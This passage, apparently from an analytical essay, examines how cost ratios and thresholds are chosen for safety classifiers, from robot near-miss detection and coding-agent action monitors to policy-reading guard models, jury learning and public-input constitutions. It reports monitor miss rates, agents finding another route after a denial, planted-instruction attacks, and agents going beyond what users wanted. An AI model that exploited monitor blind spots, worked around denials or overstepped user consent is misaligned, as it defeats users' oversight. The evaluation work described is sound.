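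The table shows the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four classifiers. All the severe failures were near misses, because the robot never hit anything in the main simulation.

| Training | Severe failures caught | Total cost of missed failures | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes balanced, severity ignored | 85.1% | 1,940 | 14.3% |
| Fixed costs | 98.5% | 313 | 33.3% |
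| Costs that vary with the situation | 99.8% | 82 | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement from varying the costs came from flagging more cases. When Ferzana set both weighted versions to a false-alarm rate of about 33%, they caught 98.6% and 98.4% of severe failures. XGBoost, a more flexible classifier, already caught 99.8% without the costs, so adding them made little difference.

The totals in the table leave out the cost of false alarms, but the other figures allow a rough estimate of when the extra caution is worthwhile. Each test set had about 6,000 uneventful examples. Using fixed costs added about 1,140 false alarms and saved 1,627 units of missed cost, which is worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about 1.4 units. Varying the costs added about 1,000 more false alarms but saved only 231 more units, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about 0.23 units. Someone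 who thinks stopping the robot needlessly is as bad as a detour, which costs 1 unit, should therefore prefer fixed costs to varying ones.

Ferzana then changed the robot's controls so that it sometimes crashed, and it hit an obstacle in 108 of 600 runs. Fixed costs raised the share of collisions caught from 85.0% to 96.6%. Varying costs raised it to 98.4%, but with a false-alarm rate of 79.9%. Ferzana thinks so many false alarms are defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

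Ferzana describes the costs of 1, 5 and 25 as "a reasonable engineering judgement"; they were not based on repair bills or injury records. With milder costs of 1, 2 and 5, Ferzana reports, the classifier still caught 96.0% of severe failures. This is good evidence that some extra weight helps catch near misses, but it doesn't show which set of costs is right, and the choice affects how cautious the robot is.

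A near miss causes no damage, so repair bills would give it a cost of zero. A cost of 5 could make sense if near misses are warnings and one in five leads to a collision, a rate that someone could measure. The cost of 25 is harder to defend as a figure for every collision. The second version adjusts for speed and distance, but not for whether the robot is about to hit a wall or a child.

### Error rates of classifiers for coding agents

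In Anthropic's tests of its classifier for coding agents, the cautious first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the real dangerous ones. Misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

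If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms in every 100,000 actions and adds about 10 misses. It therefore prevents roughly 780 false alarms for each extra miss, which makes it worth having for anyone who thinks a miss is less than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate is rough because the sample of dangerous actions is small.

A ratio of 780 is easy to accept when a mistake would overwrite a draft, but hard to accept when it would damage a hospital's database. Anthropic warns that the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, turns it off and checks each step himself when he works on live systems. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which amounts to estimating c(x) by hand.

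OpenAI's system reviews only the actions for which Codex needs special permission. Trębacz and colleagues report that, on internal traffic, it approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only roughly a false-alarm rate, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The system also blocked 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

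*Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a reviewer that sorts actions into four levels of risk. It always denies critical actions and allows high-risk ones only with sufficient authorisation from the user. This is a simple way to vary the cost with the case. Always denying critical actions works like a threshold of zero, because no probability of harm is low enough to allow one.

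Both companies argue that rare false alarms do little harm. Anthropic says that the agent usually finds another way to do the task after a denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex does so more than half the time. Frequent interruptions are more dangerous, because people stop reading the requests or turn the protection off. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests when they had to review each one. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

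This is a technical reason to avoid false alarms, since the hospital and the security researcher would both want to know if an irritating classifier leads to more harm. It does not determine how many misses are acceptable. Anthropic says that depends on what the user would otherwise do, so a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who would run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for someone who would review every action carefully.

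Reported miss rates also depend on judgements of severity. OpenAI's system blocked 99.3% of artificial attacks that used planted instructions to try to make the agent leak secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. When Trębacz and colleagues included attempts to delete or tamper with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the system mostly allowed these attempts because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If the researchers are right, many of those "misses" are correct decisions about mislabelled examples.

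### Whether damage can be measured

Actions should arguably cause less disagreement than content, because the damage they do can be measured. Raters who never agree about a joke can still agree that a file is gone and that replacing it took 40 hours. Kang and Mussmann (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*. In fraud detection, a miss costs the amount stolen and a false alarm costs the price of an investigation, but they note that there is "no external ledger" for a borderline comment.

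When there is no record of what each error actually cost, one approach sets the cost by the margin of the raters' vote. With ten raters, an error on a unanimous comment costs about seven times as much as an error on one that split them 6–4. A classifier with an error rate of 5.3% on online comments had a cost-weighted rate of only 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that divided people. But these costs measure agreement better than they measure harm. A mildly rude comment isn't worse than a possible death threat just because the raters agree about the first and split on the second.

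Developers can often estimate costs better when a classifier judges actions. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using records of past accidents, and Alemzadeh had helped to analyse 14 years of reports to American regulators about surgical robots. Better information about each case also helps. Anthropic reduced its classifier's miss rate on one set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The reply is therefore right about much of c(x), including whether a backup exists and how long a repair takes.

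An organisation's ledger records only its own losses. A bank's records show the money it lost to fraud, but not what happened to a customer whose card stopped working at a petrol station at night. Accident records also provide little information about disasters that have not happened yet, which may matter most for a new kind of agent.

Measuring a harm also does not settle how much of it to accept. Road and air deaths are equally easy to count, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that people tolerate hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles and only tens in commercial aircraft. They attribute the difference to the subjectivity of what the public accepts.

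Some objections to an action do not concern damage. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Suppose a user tells an agent to leave a folder of private letters alone, and the agent deletes it anyway, then restores it from a backup a second later. The user has lost nothing measurable. Some people would still want the system to block the deletion because the user said no, while others would see no reason to interrupt the agent. A more accurate estimate of the damage would not resolve their disagreement.

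## Procedures for choosing the values, and what each leaves open

Developers have to release a classifier even if the people it affects never agree about harm. They can be more or less open about how they choose its values, and the easiest improvement is to publish the values they chose.

### Disclosure and retesting

If a developer publishes how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, say 100 times, readers can dispute that ratio directly. For DeepMind's probe, readers have to work out the ratio from the published weights and a guess about how common attacks are. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, notes that many companies hide their models' results. Anyone harmed by one of these models then has to prove it wrong, while the company holds the evidence of how well it works.

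The labelling policy also needs to be published in full, because a summary may leave out the most important part. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky publishes its guidelines and a short definition of each label, but not the detailed rules its human moderators follow. The researchers substituted rules from Hive, whose software applies six of the nine main labels, for some of the missing ones. Adding detailed rules to the definitions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged.

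A developer can also repeat its comparisons with a range of cost ratios, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Sometimes this shows that a dispute makes no difference. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, about 24 of them harmful, Google's general model Gemini 3.5 missed 8 harmful posts and raised about 13 false alarms. Shieldstral, a specialised guard model, missed only 1 but raised about 300 false alarms. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the total costs are:

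| Cost ratio | Gemini 3.5 | Shieldstral | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 85 | 309 | Gemini 3.5 |
| 25 | 213 | 325 | Gemini 3.5 |
| 99 | 805 | 399 | Shieldstral |

Someone who puts the ratio at 9 and someone who puts it at 25 can agree on Gemini without settling their argument, but someone who puts it at 99 should prefer Shieldstral. The better choice changes from Gemini to Shieldstral at a ratio of about 41, though this figure is rough because the sample contains so few harmful posts.

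Someone still has to decide which ratios to test. A developer who tried only ratios from 5 to 30 could truthfully report that Gemini was better at every ratio tested, but that result would not help a hospital with a ratio of 500. Disclosure also doesn't change who makes the final choice, although it lets critics see what they are criticising.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A customer who dislikes a developer's labelling policy could replace it if the classifier read the policy each time it classified an item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, released in October 2025, that work this way. The customer supplies a written policy and the content to classify, and the model reasons in text before giving a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule against discussing how to cheat. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled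 examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. SafetyAnalyst's adjustable weights give customers similar freedom, but customers usually find sentences easier to edit than numbers.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the models' accuracy. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The paper also gives F1 scores on public test sets.

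| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if each item came with five policies and the model's mistakes were independent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. These classifiers also need less computing power. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

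Some values from training remain when a customer replaces the policy. OpenAI developed the approach with Safety Reasoner, a model it first trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on how to apply policies. If a customer's policy forbids "degrading" jokes, a model trained this way will probably lean towards those experts' view of which jokes are degrading, even though the customer had no say in choosing the experts.

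In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested how closely several other models follow the policy they are given. They took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons at length did so in 82%. DynaGuard, a guard model built to read policies, switched in only 36%. It seems to have learned during training to treat certain content as harmful regardless of the customer's rules. Some items may also have broken one of the remaining rules, which would still make "unsafe" a reasonable verdict. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

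The Bluesky experiment also suggests that safety classifiers adapt poorly to a new policy. Using its own list of harms, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of posts from verified organisations, none of which the researchers considered harmful. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to 4.5%, but the general model Meta built it from flagged only 2.0% under the same policy. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to follow different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, while its general counterpart flagged about 10%. Both guard models come from work on chatbots, so unfamiliarity with social media posts could explain part of the problem. In a test with 28 policies for images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) likewise reports that existing classifiers cope badly when the policy changes.

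Two models that follow the same policy can apply it differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same Bluesky policy to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and the models agreed on most posts. Where they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one would call a post rude, while the other would cite an exception and call it safe. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

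Many customers will never write a policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that accepts custom policies but has a default list of more than 80 types of risk, including politically sensitive content. A customer who keeps the default adopts the developers' judgements about politics as well as violence.

A policy also has to cover doubtful cases, and its rules for them express in words the same judgement that the cost ratio expresses as a number. OpenAI says it often starts with stricter policies when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Evidence about those risks is a technical reason to relax a rule, but the decision to start strict required a view about which mistakes would be worse.

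### Choosing a jury

Rather than write down rules, a developer could choose people and predict how they would judge each item. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a system that does this in four steps:

1. Raters label a dataset and state characteristics such as their gender, race and politics.
2. The developer fills a jury, for example with six men and six women, divided equally between four racial groups.
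3. A model predicts how each individual rater would judge a new item.
4. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

The model predicts individuals' ratings because members of a group often disagree, as participants did about reclaimed slurs. Its average error in predicting a juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

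To test whether the choice of jury mattered, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design their own juries for judging toxic comments. The proportion of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Developers who accept whoever labelled their dataset are therefore also choosing a jury.

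Jury learning leaves open who should sit on the jury. Women and Black people often suffer online harassment, which is a reason to give them more seats on juries that judge it. But one could also argue that every citizen has an equal stake in what people may say. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict. This helps an auditor see how fragile a decision is, but it would be just as useful to a developer looking for a respectable jury that would deliver a particular verdict. Gordon and colleagues say their method is progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

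### Asking the public

Public-input exercises ask a sample of people for general rules or preferences instead of a verdict on each item. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a chatbot to follow it. The chatbot showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

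The researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into two groups by similarity of opinion. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. Suppose one group contains 70% of participants and the other 30%. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.60. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the less popular statement would be included.

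*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the exercise is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group some protection, but only if the algorithm identifies it as a group. If the whole country is divided into two groups, a religious minority of 2% would have almost no effect on either share. The method also drops the statements that divide people most. It can produce rules that most people accept, but it is much less helpful with the disagreements behind a contested cost ratio.

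The organisers' other choices included writing 21 statements to start the discussion, removing irrelevant or offensive statements, and excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because a similar length made training less likely to fail. This technical consideration therefore determined how much disagreement the constitution would tolerate. The organisers also had no direct measure of whether the chatbot obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle.

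For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot responses to sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

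OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to its rules. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. An agreement rate of 80% therefore partly measures how similar the participants were to the people behind that earlier training.

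*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants to study the reasons for their preferences. People rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Unlike an ordinary vote, these ratings record how much someone cares. A criterion's influence on the final score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it has the same influence as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. A square root would have made the first twice as influential as the second, and the ratings don't determine which root is right.

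The researchers released a full version of the criteria, including contradictory ones, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per question. The shorter version is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

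All three exercises concerned how a chatbot should answer. The same methods could produce a labelling policy for a safety classifier, but participants in the exercises were not asked how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

### Formal rules for combining cost ratios

Suppose a developer did ask two equally large groups. Group A thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and group B thinks it is 99 times as bad. On its own, A would choose a threshold of 0.1 and B would choose 0.01. To combine their views, the developer first needs a common unit. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm for each group. A miss then counts as 9 units for A and 99 for B.

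One rule is to minimise the average loss. A miss then has an average loss of 54 units and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 54), or 0.018.

A developer could instead minimise the harm to whichever group is worse off. False alarms harm both groups equally and misses harm B more, so B is worse off at every threshold. The developer would therefore use B's threshold, 0.01.

The developer could also minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is the extra cost it bears because the system does not use its preferred threshold. At a threshold t between 0.01 and 0.1, A objects to blocking items that score between t and 0.1. For an item with score p, blocking costs A 1 − p on average and allowing costs 9p, so A's regret is 1 − 10p. B objects to allowing items that score between 0.01 and t, and its regret for each is 99p − (1 − p), or 100p − 1. If equal numbers of items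 have each score in this range, the total regrets are proportional to:

A: 5(0.1 − t)²

B: 50(t − 0.01)²

As t rises, A's regret falls and B's grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at a threshold of 0.032. Unlike the other two results, this one depends on how the scores are distributed. It also depends on summing regret over all the items. If the developer minimised the largest regret separately for each item, the threshold would be 0.018, the same as for the average cost.

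The Equifax question, with its score of 0.03, would be blocked under the first two rules and answered under the third. But all three results rely on the unit, much as the average of the hospital's and the researcher's ratios depended on how the survey question was worded. If a miss costs each group 1 unit instead, a false alarm costs A 1/9 and B 1/99, and the thresholds change:

| What the rule minimises | Threshold if a false alarm costs each group 1 | Threshold if a miss costs each group 1 |
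|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Cost to the worse-off group | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Largest regret | 0.032 | 0.056 |

With the second unit, A is the worse-off group, and the system answers the Equifax question under every rule. Elkan showed that multiplying one group's costs by a constant does not change the threshold that the group would choose alone. But when a developer combines two groups, the constant determines how much each group's losses count. A developer who uses the first unit assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for both groups, while one who uses the second assumes that a miss is equally bad for both. A survey of cost ratios cannot show which assumption is right, because each ratio compares two errors for the same group.

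These rules also reward exaggeration. With the first unit, if B claimed a ratio of 999 instead of 99, the threshold would fall from 0.018 to 0.002 under the average, from 0.010 to 0.001 under the worse-off rule, and from 0.032 to 0.010 under the regret rule. The regret rule is proportionally the least sensitive of the three here, which is a reasonable argument for using it when people know how the developer will use their answers.

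### Who should have the authority to choose

Someone still has to adopt a rule for combining views and decide whose views to include. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects often want different things, and LaCroix concludes that choosing between these aims is a governance problem that engineering alone cannot solve.

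Developers currently make most of these choices. They know their classifiers' error rates best and can respond to a new kind of attack within days. But they have a stronger commercial reason to avoid annoying customers than to protect outsiders, and the public never gave them this role. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the 84-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 as an attempt to instil the company's chosen values in its model, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* credits Anthropic with resisting government pressure over military uses of Claude, but argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

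Deployers, the companies that put a classifier into their own products, know more about the setting. The operator of a children's app and the operator of a security-training site have good reasons to want different thresholds. But a deployer may choose badly, and other people may suffer for it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The service wrongly matched several members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for such a high-risk task. If the ACLU could ignore the recommendation, a police force presumably could too. Dobbe and colleagues see the dispute as partly about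 whether safety means keeping to what Amazon agreed with its customers or protecting the public.

Letting users choose the values allows for differences between people but, like personalised filters, fails when the harm falls on someone else. If a user wants help breaking into a stranger's server, a miss does that user no harm. If the harm of a miss is set to zero, the threshold formula gives a threshold of 1, so the system would block nothing.

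The affected public includes that stranger, who has an obvious claim to a say. But someone who never uses the chatbot loses nothing directly from its false alarms, and would want a threshold of 0 if they considered only their own interests. Most people care about others to some extent, so neither extreme is likely in practice. Still, the two calculations are a strong reason not to leave the decision entirely to people who are harmed by only one kind of error. The affected public is also hard to consult, since a cyberattack could hit almost anyone.

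Legislators can take account of both groups, can bind companies that would ignore a recommendation, and have to answer to voters. However, they are slow, and their laws apply only within their borders. They also could not write all the details, since Meta's moderation policy alone runs to more than 26,000 words by Majumdar and colleagues' count. A government might also abuse the power to define harm, for example by requiring classifiers to block the "politically sensitive content" on SingGuard's list. This danger is much smaller for a law covering only nerve agents than for one covering offensive speech.

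Legislators, deployers and users could share the decision. A law might set the highest permitted threshold for a few grave harms, and deployers and users could then choose stricter settings but not looser ones. This would protect third parties from a careless user, but an overcautious deployer could still block a security student's requests. The law might therefore need to limit false alarms as well, and legislators would have to weigh missed harms against false alarms to set both limits.

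Dobbe and colleagues also want people to be able to object throughout a system's design, training and use, instead of only being consulted at the start. An appeals process would help users challenge wrongful blocks, and the developer could learn which groups suffer most of them. But appeals alone could bias the system towards leniency, because users know when a classifier has refused their request, while victims of an attack will rarely find out that a classifier let it through.
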